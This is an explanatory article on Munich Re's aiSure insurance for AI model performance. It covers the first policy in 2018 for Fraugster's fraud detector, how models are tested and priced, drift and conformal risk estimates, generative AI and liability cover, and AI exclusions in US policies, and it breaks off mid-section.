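# Munich Re's aiSure: insurance for the performance of AI models

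## The first policy: a fraud detector insured in 2018

aiSure is a line of insurance from Munich Re, a German company founded in 1880, that pays out when an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs worse than a contract says it should. According to Munich Re's *aiSure™*, the current product page, the company sells this cover both to businesses that make AI and to businesses that use it, and some versions extend to lawsuits. The line began in 2018 with a single customer, a Berlin start-up called Fraugster whose software looked for fraud in online card payments. The insurance journalist Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, credited Munich Re with being the first to sell insurance behind the promises that AI vendors make about their products.

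### Insurers, reinsurers and guarantees

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays for the losses that fall on a few of them. It can set a price because losses across a large group are fairly predictable, even when nobody can say who will suffer them. A reinsurer takes over part of an insurer's losses in return for part of the premiums. Munich Re is mainly a reinsurer, though it also sells policies directly through subsidiaries.

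Jascha Prosiegel, who led Munich Re's underwriting of AI risks in North America, compared insuring AI to reinsurance in a talk to actuaries (Prosiegel 2023, *Insuring AI*). A reinsurer covers the risk that claims on a portfolio of policies will use up more of the premiums than expected. An AI model produces a portfolio of predictions, some of which will be wrong, and an insurer can cover the risk that the share of errors is higher than expected. The parallel holds only up to a point, because house fires in different towns are largely independent, whereas a model that misclassifies one new kind of fraud will keep doing so until somebody notices.

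A performance guarantee is a seller's promise to compensate the buyer if a product falls short of a stated level. Munich Re insured such guarantees before it turned to AI, starting in 2009 with solar panel manufacturers' guarantees of their panels' output (Insurance Journal, 2012).

Buyers of AI models have more reason than most to want such a promise, because they usually cannot tell how a vendor arrived at its accuracy figure or whether it will hold on their own data. Michael Berger, then head of Munich Re's AI insurance team, told Banham that business users "might not be able to fully estimate the error probability". The alternative is a long trial, which takes up both sides' time. A guarantee pays the buyer if the model underperforms. It also suggests that the vendor trusts its model, since a vendor that expected frequent failures would find the guarantee expensive to offer. *Healthy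 Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes warranties and proof of insurance as ways to close the "trust gap" between young AI vendors and wary corporate customers. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, though it does not depend on his employer's product.

A young company's guarantee is worth only what the company can pay. Paying out on a guarantee large enough to reassure a customer could bankrupt the vendor. Insurance lets the vendor offer the guarantee and pass most of the risk to a company with far more capital.

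### What Munich Re insured

Max Laemmle and Chen Zamir founded Fraugster in 2014. By 2018 its software was screening several million payments a day, each in milliseconds, while most sellers still checked payments by hand or with fixed rules. Fraugster also offered to reimburse its clients for fraud that the software missed. Munich Re announced in a press release on 23 April 2018 that it had tested the algorithm and insured this offer (*Munich Re, Fraugster improve security of online sales with artificial intelligence*, carried by Insurance-Canada.ca, 2018). The policy came from Great Lakes Insurance SE, a Munich Re subsidiary that sells insurance directly to companies.

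The release called the examination a "seal of approval" but gave little detail about it. A longer account, Munich Re's *Artificial intelligence improves security of e-commerce*, reports that the insurer examined the statistical models, how the algorithm learned from new transactions, its predictions on data it had not yet encountered, and the IT infrastructure. Munich Re also assessed the quality of Fraugster's data scientists and Fraugster's appetite for further development. The test on unseen data bears most directly on price, because a model can score well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones. Munich Re published neither the error rate it found nor the premium it charged, and it explained only later how it turns test results into a price.

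In May 2018, the Swiss payment company SIX Payment Services launched Fraud Free, a service for merchants built on Fraugster's software (SIX Payment Services, 2018). When a shopper placed an online order, the shop's payment system sent Fraugster details of the cardholder, the device and the type of purchase. Fraugster added thousands of further data points and returned a decision in as little as 15 milliseconds. It took over "the full liability" for every payment it accepted.

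If Fraugster accepts a payment made with a stolen card, the real cardholder complains to the bank, and the bank takes the money back from the merchant in what is called a chargeback. The merchant has then lost both the goods and the payment. The merchant claims the loss from Fraugster, which reimburses the merchant and is then reimbursed by Great Lakes. The merchant has no contract with Great Lakes. In the podcast *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther described the same order of payment for another insured vendor, in which the client brings proof of the error to the vendor, the vendor pays, and the vendor then takes proof of its own loss to Munich Re.

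A rough calculation shows why Fraugster wanted to be rid of this liability. According to the April release, Fraugster's clients had sales of roughly €100 billion, and sellers lost an average of 1.5% of their revenue to fraud. If 1% of those sales carried the guarantee, fraud at the average rate would come to €15 million before any screening. The software was meant to stop most of that, but the sum is about as large as Fraugster's whole funding round later that year, and a few bad months could have seriously damaged the company.

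The policy covered fraudulent payments that the software accepted, but merchants got no compensation for sales lost when it refused honest ones. Wrongful refusals may lose merchants more money than fraud does. FF News' *Anti-fraud start-up Fraugster raises $14m in new series B round* put the loss from them at $17 for every dollar lost to fraud. It referred readers to a Fraugster report for more, so the estimate probably comes from Fraugster, which had a product to sell. Even if the ratio was much lower, Fraugster had an incentive to refuse more payments at the merchants' expense, because doing so could reduce the claims against it and therefore the claims on Great Lakes. Competition restrained it, since SIX was advertising the service on the basis of fewer wrongful refusals and up to 15% more revenue.

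### Two descriptions of the trigger

The trigger of a policy is the event that obliges the insurer to pay. In the 2018 announcement on Insurance-Canada.ca, the trigger is any single fraudulent transaction "wrongly deemed legitimate". In Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021), Fraugster instead compensates its clients for underperformance, as shown by "a higher-than-expected chargeback rate", and Great Lakes indemnifies Fraugster for those payments.

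Suppose there are a million accepted payments of €100 each, with an expected chargeback rate of 0.2%. If the actual rate matches, there are 2,000 chargebacks, worth €200,000. An insurer that pays for every missed fraud owes all of it, while an insurer that pays only for losses above the expected rate owes nothing. If the rate rises to 0.3%, the first owes €300,000 and the second €100,000.

Under the first design, most of the insurer's payouts cover losses that everyone expected. The insurer has to collect that money in premiums beforehand and add a charge for its service, so the vendor is largely paying to get its own money back. The second design insures only unexpected losses, which is also how Prosiegel described the insurance of AI in general. It is cheaper and suits an insurer better, but it is a weaker promise to the merchant, who has to absorb the ordinary level of fraud.

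The chargeback rate comes from payment records, so nobody has to argue over individual decisions. But it is an imperfect measure of the model. Cardholders also dispute payments because goods never arrived, or because they want a refund while keeping the goods, so a contract has to specify which disputes count. The rate also depends on the number of fraud attempts. If a model catches nine frauds in ten and attempts double, the number of missed frauds doubles too, even though the model is no worse. An insurer that accepts this trigger therefore covers the risk of a rise in fraud attempts as well as the risk of poor model performance.

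The habits of honest customers can change as well. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about a card-fraud model, from a company he did not name, that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. When ordinary people began to book that way during the pandemic, the model flagged more legitimate transactions and missed more fraud. The vendor could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re had several small losses.

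The guarantee may have changed between 2018 and 2021, or Fraugster may have offered different terms to different clients. It is less likely that the two descriptions fit a single contract, with the 2018 announcement giving the kind of error and the 2021 case study giving the level at which payment began, because at the SIX launch Fraugster accepted liability for every payment it approved. Munich Re has not published the policy. It also did not settle permanently on the 2021 design. Its current *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives the example of a vendor that guarantees to catch all fraudulent transactions, with a payout for each one missed.

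### Tester, insurer and investor

In November 2018, about six months after the announcement, Munich Re invested in Fraugster (Intelligent Insurer, *Munich Re invests in Fraugster, seals partnership for fraud detection*, 2018). It invested through HSB Ventures, its venture capital arm, as part of a $14 million round led by CommerzVentures (Sheehan, *Anti-fraud start-up Fraugster raises $14mn in funding, backed by Munich Re*, 2018). FF News did not report how much Munich Re contributed.

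This complicates the seal of approval. Bärnreuther has compared Munich Re's role to that of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, except that Munich Re also stakes its own money on the result. That stake gives it a reason to be strict, because an insurer who passes a bad product has to pay the claims, while an inspector may only lose some reputation. But a shareholder gains when the company sells more, which is what the seal was meant to help it do.

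Munich Re tested and insured the algorithm before it invested in the company, which counts in its favour. Any later review, though, would have come from a part-owner. The 2021 case study recommends having "a third party" evaluate and guarantee the software, and it does not mention that this third party had invested in the company. This does not show that the test was lenient, but a merchant relying on it would have wanted to know about the investment.

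### When the vendor fails

On 17 January 2023 a Berlin court appointed a provisional insolvency administrator for Fraugster Services GmbH. Under German law, such an administrator oversees a company's assets while the court decides whether to open full proceedings. The administrator's firm, PLUTA, attributed the insolvency to the failure of a funding round that the company needed, which was part of a planned merger or sale. The company had more than 50 employees and its services were still running. The administrator was looking for a buyer and called customer feedback "very good". PLUTA's account does not suggest that the fraud model had failed or that claims under the guarantee contributed.

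The episode does expose a weakness in the design. Great Lakes insured Fraugster, which in turn owed the merchants. If a vendor becomes insolvent while it owes money on its guarantee, its customers may have to claim alongside its other creditors, even though the insurer backing the guarantee is solvent. Whether the insurance money reaches them would depend on the policy's wording and insolvency law.

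Munich Re had met this problem before, in its solar and battery insurance. Its solar cover did not protect the owners of solar parks against a manufacturer's insolvency until 2012, when the company introduced a separate product aimed at parks of more than 20 megawatts. Insurance Journal noted that banks might refuse to lend without such cover. For the battery insurance, Scholz (2021), in *Energy Storage System*, listed insolvency protection as an add-on for large investment projects.

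Munich Re has not published who receives an aiSure payout if the vendor no longer exists. The product page says the insurance enables vendors to indemnify their clients, which implies that the money goes through the vendor. The FAQ tells vendors that Munich Re will "compensate your customers", which could mean direct payment or just be loose marketing. Neither page mentions insolvency. A customer choosing an insured start-up over an uninsured one would do well to ask what happens to the payout if the start-up fails.

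### When aiSure got its name

Munich Re now dates its first AI policy to 2018 and describes it as cover for an anti-fraud model, which matches the Fraugster policy. The name aiSure is harder to date. The April 2018 announcement does not use it and credits the work to a "Special Enterprise Risk Team". Banham wrote that Munich Re launched aiSure at the end of 2018, about eight months after the Fraugster policy. He may have meant when Munich Re turned a one-off contract into a generally available product, or he may have applied a later name to an earlier event. The 2021 case study uses only the name "Insure AI". US trademark records collected in GleanMark's *MÜNCHENER RÜCKVERSICHERUNGS-GESELLSCHAFT AKTIENGESELLSCHAFT IN MÜNCHEN* show an application for AISURE on 8 April 2021 and registration on 7 June 2022. The insurance therefore dates from April 2018 and the name from April 2021 at the latest,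 since a company can use a name before applying to register it.

According to Banham, few companies bought the product at first. Business picked up as more companies put AI into daily use, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated team to expand it. But a year later, Damion Walker, who ran the technology practice at the insurance broker Gallagher, told Banham that no client had asked about insuring AI. Martin Eling, a professor of insurance management at the University of St. Gallen, called aiSure "just play money" for a company of Munich Re's size. He thought the real return would be data, because an insurer that started early would know in five or ten years how often AI models fail and how much the failures cost.

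## How Munich Re tests and prices a model, 2019 to 2023

The 2018 policy insured a vendor's promise to its customers. Munich Re kept that form of cover and added a second that covers a company's own losses when a model it relies on performs badly. To price either one, Munich Re has to estimate how often the model will fail during the coming year, and past test results provide only part of the information it needs.

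### Vendor cover and own-damage cover

Munich Re now calls the insured vendor guarantee "aiSure – Contractual Liabilities". Its white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees to catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Under the second form, own-damage cover, the company that runs the model holds the policy and claims for its own losses. Munich Re used to sell this cover as aiSelf and now calls it "aiSure – Own Damages".

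Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* illustrates own-damage cover with the example of a regional bank that makes mortgage loans. The bank has relied on property valuers, and its professional indemnity insurance has protected it if they set a value too high. It now wants to use its own model to value properties, but worries that the model will overvalue them when the loan is signed. Munich Re reviews the model and then covers losses from any mistake "that a human valuer would not have made".

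That condition would be hard to apply, because valuers disagree with one another and no valuer has looked at the house. A workable contract would need something measurable, such as a maximum percentage error or a sample of properties that human valuers also assess. The reference to the signing date suggests that the insurer would pay for a valuation that was wrong on that date, but not for a later fall in house prices.

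The insured loss can also be the cost of extra work. In Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, Michael Berger described a client whose models picked out harmful social media posts, such as offers of drugs or weapons, so that moderators could deal with the critical ones first. If the models did worse than promised, the platform might need more moderators or longer shifts, and the guarantee would compensate it for that cost.

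### The due diligence

An applicant fills in a form about the use case, the type of model and how performance is measured. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the people who built the model, as Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger. For a model that detects malware, they bring in Munich Re's cybersecurity experts too. The two sides also agree on which cases the model is valid for, and the guarantee covers only those. For example, if a vendor had tested a valuation model only on city flats, the guarantee might cover its valuations of flats but not of farms.

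Prosiegel divided the examination into a review of the process and a review of the performance data. The process review starts with the business problem, including the decision the model supports and the consequences of getting it wrong. It then covers the data and the features (the measured inputs the model uses). Munich Re's FAQ page lists among the dangers training data that does not represent the cases the model will handle.

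Berger told Emerj that his team also looks at how people label the data and whether they do so consistently over time. If moderators begin to count milder posts as harmful, for example, the measured error rate can rise even though the model has not changed, and the insurer could have to pay a claim because the labeling changed.

The insurer next reviews training and testing, where it wants a statistically sound procedure. The process review ends with monitoring and updating. Bärnreuther said that Munich Re asks how quickly a team could retrain its model and release it if something like the pandemic happened again. The card-fraud vendor with the hotel-booking problem had been too slow to update its model.

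Prosiegel lists four parts of the review of performance data: stress tests, variation over time, variation across subsets and the business outlook. An average leaves out much of this. Suppose two models each make errors in 1% of cases over a year, but one stays close to 1% every month while the other swings between 0.2% and 3%. Guaranteeing an error rate of no more than 1.5% in any month would cost an insurer little for the first model and a lot for the second. Similarly, a fraud model with a good overall record may do badly on gift cards, which matters little until the vendor signs a client that sells mostly gift cards. The vendor's business plans therefore affect the risk, even if the model doesn't change.

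Munich Re uses all this to estimate a probability distribution for the performance measure, meaning the range of error rates that might occur and how likely each one is. The guaranteed threshold depends on that distribution. The premium depends on the quality of the model, the stability of its performance, and the threshold. Bärnreuther said that guaranteeing 100% and guaranteeing 99% have different prices.

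Munich Re describes the process and its criteria in a white paper, *De-Risking AI Ventures*. It makes only a summary openly available, on the web page for its *Generating content with AI*. In the summary, Munich Re promises that only reliable products obtain cover, but it gives no criteria. It has not published its pass marks, the share of applicants it rejects or the formula for setting a premium from test results. A customer who hears that a vendor has passed therefore cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

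### CertAI, a separate service

Munich Re also sells an examination without insurance. Munich Re's *CertAI* (2022), a press release of 17 May, introduced a service for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, using six criteria: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, robustness, functional and cyber security, and data protection. Munich Re's partners were CertX, a Swiss certification start-up in which it had held a stake since late 2021, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The criteria probably come from Fraunhofer IAIS, whose *AI Assessment Catalog* has nearly the same six, with "reliability" in place of "robustness".

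A CertAI customer gets a verdict to show to clients, investors and regulators, while an aiSure customer gets money if the model underperforms. A model can qualify for one and not the other. A lending model might predict defaults accurately but fail on fairness because it treats one group of applicants worse than another. A fair and transparent model might miss too many defaults for anyone to guarantee its performance. Of CertAI's criteria, robustness is the closest to what aiSure insures.

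### Drift

Models are tested on past data, but a policy covers their future performance. Prosiegel distinguished two ways in which future data can differ from past data. In covariate shift, the distribution of the model's inputs X, written P(X), changes between training and use, while the relationship between those inputs and the outcome Y that the model tries to predict, written P(Y|X), stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes.

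Suppose the bank trained its model mostly on city flats and then opened branches in the countryside. In this case of covariate shift, farmhouses are worth the same as before, but the model is used to value many more of them and does so poorly. If house prices then fall by 15%, a flat with the same features is worth less, which is concept drift. Bärnreuther mentioned a real case of concept drift in which a model kept overvaluing houses after prices had dropped and cost its owner more than $300 million. The hotel-booking case involved both kinds of change, since both the mix of bookings and their link to fraud changed.

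Collecting more of the old data only makes the insurer more certain of a number that no longer applies. The bank can notice one kind of drift, an influx of farmhouses in its loan applications, within days, but it may not discover the other kind, which makes its valuations too high, until houses sell. Munich Re limits the damage by writing one-year policies. For fraud detection even a year is long, since criminals change their methods as soon as the old ones stop working.

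### From past errors to a probability

In 2023, researchers from Munich Re and the University of Oxford, including Berger, published a way to estimate how likely a model's error is to exceed a given tolerance. Their paper, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), covers models that predict a number, such as a price or the health of a battery. The method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its future errors without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

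In ordinary conformal prediction, the user chooses a probability and gets an interval. In Emerj's *Quantifying AI Risk*, Berger gave the example of a model that values a house at between $800,000 and $1.2 million with 90% confidence, instead of at $1 million. An insurer instead starts with an interval fixed by the contract, say $100,000 either side of the model's valuation, and needs the probability that the true value lies outside it.

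Singh and colleagues therefore ran the procedure in reverse, looking for the widest conformal interval that still fits inside the contract's interval. Conformal prediction limits how often the true value can fall outside the conformal interval. Since the contract's interval contains the conformal one, the true value falls outside the contract's interval no more often, so the same limit is a cautious estimate of the chance of failure.

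If the tolerance is the same for every prediction, and future cases resemble past ones, the calculation comes down to counting. Take n past predictions on cases the model did not train on, and let k be the number whose error was at least as large as the tolerance. The estimated probability of failure, α, is

α = k / (n + 1)

If 40 of 999 past valuations were wrong by $100,000 or more, this short formula gives an α of 40/1,000, or 4%, which is slightly too low. The general formula in the same paper also counts the largest error inside the tolerance, which makes α 41/1,000. The difference is small here, but it matters for a model with no recorded failures. After 99 predictions without a failure, the short formula gives a risk of zero, which no insurer could base a premium on, and the general formula gives 1%.

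The proof that the estimate is cautious holds only on average across many models. An insurer could still underestimate the risk of a single model that happened to do unusually well on its test data. The probability is also an average over all inputs, so it may be too low for farmhouses and too high for flats.

To check the method, Singh and colleagues simulated data for which they could closely approximate the true probability. The outcome averaged about 85, with a standard deviation of about 20, and they set a tolerance of 10 either side of the prediction. They fitted four types of model to datasets of between 100 and 1,000 points, and repeated each test 100 times with different splits into training and test data. The models' typical error (root-mean-square error) ranged from 5.37 for the best, a polynomial regression, to 10.53 for the worst, a linear regression. The data contained random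 noise with a standard deviation of 5, so even a perfect model's error would have exceeded the tolerance about 5% of the time.

In every setting, the average estimated chance of staying within tolerance was lower than the true figure, as an insurer would want. The estimates varied less from trial to trial when there was more data or a better model. A version called jackknife+, which retrains the model repeatedly with one data point left out each time, came closest to the true figure. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker, allowing the true risk to be up to twice the average estimate, but the simulations showed no such gap.

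Using the polynomial model and 1,000 data points, the researchers then introduced covariate shift by drawing the test points unevenly. They increased the shift from 0 to 200 on their scale. All versions worked under a mild shift, but as it grew, the ordinary versions began to underestimate the risk of failure. Versions that reweighted the past errors still gave cautious estimates on average, but those estimates became much more scattered. Reweighting means that if farmhouses are twice as common among new applications as in the old data, each past error on a farmhouse counts twice as much.

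This result offers an insurer limited reassurance, because Singh and colleagues assumed that the correct weights were known. An insurer setting a price in January would have to guess what applications will arrive in October. Reweighting also cannot help with a type of house that never appeared in the old data, and it does nothing about concept drift. Singh and colleagues left sudden changes in markets and customer behaviour to future work. A year later, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2024) published a version under the same title in conference proceedings, in which they reported better accuracy than related methods.

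### Models that choose between categories

A fraud detector chooses a category, so its answer is either right or wrong and there is no distance to measure. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to such models. A classifier usually attaches a probability to each category, but it tends to be overconfident about its top choice. The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts the probabilities so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The researchers compared their conformal approach with several calibration techniques and with the unadjusted probabilities on five sets of images.

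The conformal approach generally did best on the three collections with about 100 categories or fewer, but a calibration technique called histogram binning was more accurate on the two with more categories, ImageNet and Places365. Another calibration technique, isotonic regression, was often accurate but tended to underestimate the risk. The conformal approach needed less tuning and worked better when there was little data to calibrate it.

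Ghandwani and colleagues conclude that their approach was cautious throughout, although in their detailed results for one collection, CIFAR-100, they claim this only for most models. They also have no proof of caution like the one for numerical predictions. With many categories, the estimates could be much too high, and an insurer would then overcharge good vendors. The best model in the study gave the right answer 88% of the time when allowed a single answer, well below the 99% in Munich Re's fraud example. The researchers did not test drift and name it as the next problem to solve.

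Munich Re refers to both papers on its FAQ page, where it also says it has methods to price performance risk automatically and in real time. It has not shown how much its quotes depend on either paper.

### A worked price

In *Algorithmic Insurance*, a talk on the joint project with Munich Re, Singh (2023) outlined how to get from these probabilities to a premium. Multiplying the number of times a model is used by the probability that it underperforms and by the cost of each failure gives the expected cost of all failures. For a policy that pays only above a threshold, the insurer also needs to know how much failures vary from year to year.

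The following example is invented. A fraud detector misses 8 frauds in an average year, and each costs €100. A policy pays €100 for every miss beyond the tenth. In an average year it pays nothing, but some years are worse than average. If the misses occur independently and at a steady rate, their number N follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k misses is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the average, here 8. The policy pays €100 if there are 11 misses, €200 if there are 12, and so on, so the expected payout is

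€100 × [1 × P(N = 11) + 2 × P(N = 12) + 3 × P(N = 13) + …]

= €100 × [1 × 0.072 + 2 × 0.048 + 3 × 0.030 + …] ≈ €43

The policy pays out in about 18% of years. Suppose that drift raises the average to 15 misses. With λ = 15, the same sum gives an expected payout of about €514, and the policy pays out in 88% of years. The average number of misses has not quite doubled, but the expected payout is twelve times as large. An insurer that saw a one-in-ten chance of such drift would need to charge about €90 to break even (0.9 × €43 + 0.1 × €514), before expenses or profit. That is more than twice the price based on the test results alone.

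A different policy might pay for every miss, including the first ten, once there are more than ten.

| Average misses a year | Expected payout, misses beyond the tenth only | Expected payout, all misses once there are more than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | €43 | €227 |
| 15 | €514 | €1,395 |

If the model does not drift, the second policy costs about five times as much as the first. It also gives a vendor near the threshold good reason to find one more miss, because it pays nothing for ten misses and €1,100 for eleven. Under the first policy, the eleventh miss adds only €100. Berger told Emerj that Munich Re makes the payout depend on the size of the shortfall, partly to discourage clients from exaggerating a model's failures.

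Both columns probably understate the cost, because real misses tend to cluster. That makes bad years more common than the Poisson formula implies, even if the long-run average stays at eight.

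## Generative AI, legal liability and Munich Re's published arguments, 2024 to 2026

Munich Re's pricing method needs a record of past predictions, each marked right or wrong. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rarely provides such a record because its outputs often have no single right answer. Two good summaries of a contract, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. Munich Re dates its first insurance of a large language model to 2019. *Insuring Generative AI*, published in February 2024, explained how the company would cover such models more widely.

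### Defining an error

Users disagree about what makes a good answer, and they may not notice a hallucination (a plausible but false statement) until much later. A general-purpose model's skill also varies between tasks. GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, but could not solve complex problems in programming contests. An insurer would learn little about any one use of a model from a single error rate for all its uses.

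Munich Re's remedy is to insure a model's performance on one specified task. The vendor restricts the topics and format of the questions, and the vendor and insurer agree on what counts as false or harmful. They then test the model on the whole range of permitted questions or a representative sample. If the data is too sensitive for that, as in medicine or law, people can grade the answers while the model is in use. Testers can compare an answer with a reference answer in the model's latent space, the numerical form in which it represents content, so the wording doesn't have to match. Each answer is then either acceptable or unacceptable, and the insurer can count failures as it would for a fraud detector.

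Suppose an airline's chatbot answers only questions about refunds, and its vendor guarantees that 98% of the answers will be correct. In a test of 1,000 questions, 15 answers are wrong and another 10 are accurate but leave out a deadline. The error rate is 1.5%, or 2.5% if the contract counts omissions as errors, and only the higher rate breaches the guarantee.

Under this design, the insurance pays if there is a loss and the model has missed its threshold. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), a white paper on legal liability, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discount retrospectively. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to reimburse him. A chatbot that was right 98% of the time could make that mistake and still meet its threshold, in which case the airline would bear the cost.

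### When the foundation model changes

Many generative AI products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company owns and can update. In *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re cites research that found that GPT-4 got worse over time, and notes that users often cannot tell when or how an update happened. Munich Re therefore requires closer monitoring from vendors that build on such models. It lists possible responses to a change: pause the guarantee or the policy, move the guaranteed threshold, or change the price.

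If an update doubled the chatbot's error rate to 3%, pausing only the insurance would leave the vendor to pay its customers itself when claims were most likely. If the guarantee paused too, the airline would lose its protection. A new threshold of 96% would keep the cover but weaken the airline's guarantee. Only a higher price would leave the added risk with Munich Re. The white paper does not specify who chooses between these responses or how much notice the vendor gets, and a customer would want to know both before relying on the guarantee.

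### Bias, copyright and privacy

A court or regulator often decides whether an AI system has discriminated, infringed copyright or violated privacy. But an insurer needs a measure it can apply beforehand, and that measure may not match the legal test.

To insure against bias, the insurer and the client have to choose a fairness metric. In a 2024 interview, Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, Berger said his team turns the risk of discrimination into an error ratio based on such a metric. But reasonable metrics can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 30 of 100 from another. A screening model that makes no errors passes a test of equal error rates, but it fails a test of equal acceptance rates because it accepts 50% of the first group and 30% of the second.

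The owner of a model that meets the agreed metric can still lose a discrimination lawsuit. If many employers use the same model, several class actions could follow. Munich Re nevertheless considers the risk insurable once both sides have agreed on a metric and a tolerance. Its 2024 white paper already listed a version of aiSure for discrimination lawsuits and gave the example of a university that uses AI to screen applications.

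To assess copyright risk, the insurer can measure how closely a model's output resembles protected works. It can also compare the model's probability of producing an image with that of a version trained without the protected works. If the two probabilities are close, the model probably did not copy. US courts ask instead whether two works are "substantially similar" and whether the use was fair, and neither question can be settled by a similarity score. In early 2024, Munich Re was prepared to insure the probability of a violation under a narrower, agreed definition. It aimed to offer "full liability" insurance later, as court decisions made the law clearer.

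On its FAQ page, Munich Re now advertises an aiSure IP Liability policy that protects both providers and users of generative AI against lawsuits over "substantially similar" output. The policy also covers legal costs arising from an alleged infringement, even if the defendant wins. The page is undated, but Berger said in the 2024 interview that his team was still working with clients to structure copyright cover, so the policy probably appeared later. The description mentions only output, whereas most copyright cases over AI models in early 2024 concerned the use of protected works as training data.

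For privacy, one measurable standard is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model's output reveals little about any one person. Formally, if D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person's data, and M is the training procedure, then for any set of outcomes S

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually a less accurate model. An insurer can also simulate attacks that try to extract personal data and count how many succeed. The legal definition is broader. One US government definition includes information that identifies a person only in combination with other information, which the insurer may not know about. In a 2009 lawsuit, a woman alleged that supposedly anonymous data released by Netflix for a contest could reveal that she was a lesbian. Munich Re's FAQ page names policies for copyright and discrimination but none specifically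 for privacy, though its general liability version extends to unspecified "other liabilities".

### Lawsuits and silent AI

In *Mind the Gap*, Munich Re considered who would pay when AI caused harm in the United States. It counted 137 lawsuits in a George Washington University database as of February 2024, the earliest from 2004. Early cases concerned issues such as due process and privacy, while discrimination and copyright became more common later. Volunteers maintain the database, which includes cases only loosely connected with AI. The count shows growing legal activity, but most of the cases were still open, so an insurer can learn little from it about what a typical case costs.

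Few ordinary business policies mentioned AI at the time. Many liability policies cover any cause of harm that they do not exclude, so they covered some AI losses by default, even though insurers had not charged for the risk. Insurers call this "silent AI".

Munich Re thought existing policies would probably cover physical injury and damage. If an AI system controlling a chemical process caused a fire, a property policy could pay for the building, a general liability policy for injured bystanders and a workers' compensation policy for injured employees. An insurer that had sold all three would pay under each of them for the same error. Technology policies might pay if an AI product failed so badly that it was useless, but probably not if a chatbot occasionally hallucinated.

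Munich Re was less sure about copyright claims and regulatory fines. It considered discrimination and financial losses without physical damage underinsured. A car maker would have such a financial loss if it had to stop production for weeks while it retrained a faulty model. These gaps are close to what aiSure sells, so Munich Re had a commercial interest in finding them. It acknowledged that brokers and another insurer had reached contradictory conclusions about what existing policies cover.

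The paper's forecast was based on a comparison with cyber insurance. Early cyber policies were narrow and tailor-made, as AI policies were in 2024. Insurers then realised that their property and liability policies might cover hacking losses too, and that one attack could affect many customers. They excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies, which led more companies to buy separate cyber insurance. Munich Re expected insurers to start excluding AI losses as well.

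### Exclusions and HSB's liability cover

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published six forms in July 2025 that exclude generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. These are records of insurers' filings with state regulators, so one insurer filing in 20 states could account for 20 of them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, cautioned that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

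The broadest ISO form excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes gave the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and might then have a later claim denied. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expected disputes over how broadly such wording applies, though he thought insurers had good reason to worry. A badly calibrated AI inspection system can pass an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of claims rather than one. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

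Munich Re also sells insurance for the gap left by the exclusions. Its American subsidiary HSB announced AI Liability Insurance for small and medium-sized businesses on 18 March 2026. The product covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes libel and copyright infringement. In one of HSB's examples, a shop assistant uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the instructions cause a leak. On its current product page, HSB presents the insurance as a response to the ISO exclusions.

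Unlike the original aiSure, this product is triggered by a lawsuit, so nobody has to measure an error rate. HSB also describes no examination of the customer's model. It sells the product only through partner insurers, which add it to their own business policies. In March the product still needed regulators' approval. In August, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) replaced the excluded cover. HSB may still have been waiting for approval, or Trades Coverage may have overlooked an add-on that customers cannot buy separately.

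### Errors that occur together

Accumulation risk is the risk that one fault causes losses under many policies at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 policies, each with a 10% chance of costing €1 million in a year. The expected cost is €10 million, whether or not the failures have a common cause. But the standard deviation of the total, in millions of euros, is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between losses on any two policies. If the losses are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is €3 million. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to €9.9 million. If all the policies always fail together, one year in ten costs €100 million.

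In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin studied how strongly the errors of different models are correlated. Li and Sarna work for Munich Re and Lin for HSB. For models that predict a number, they defined the error as the true value minus the prediction. For classifiers, the error was 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They treated a correlation above 0.7 as strong.

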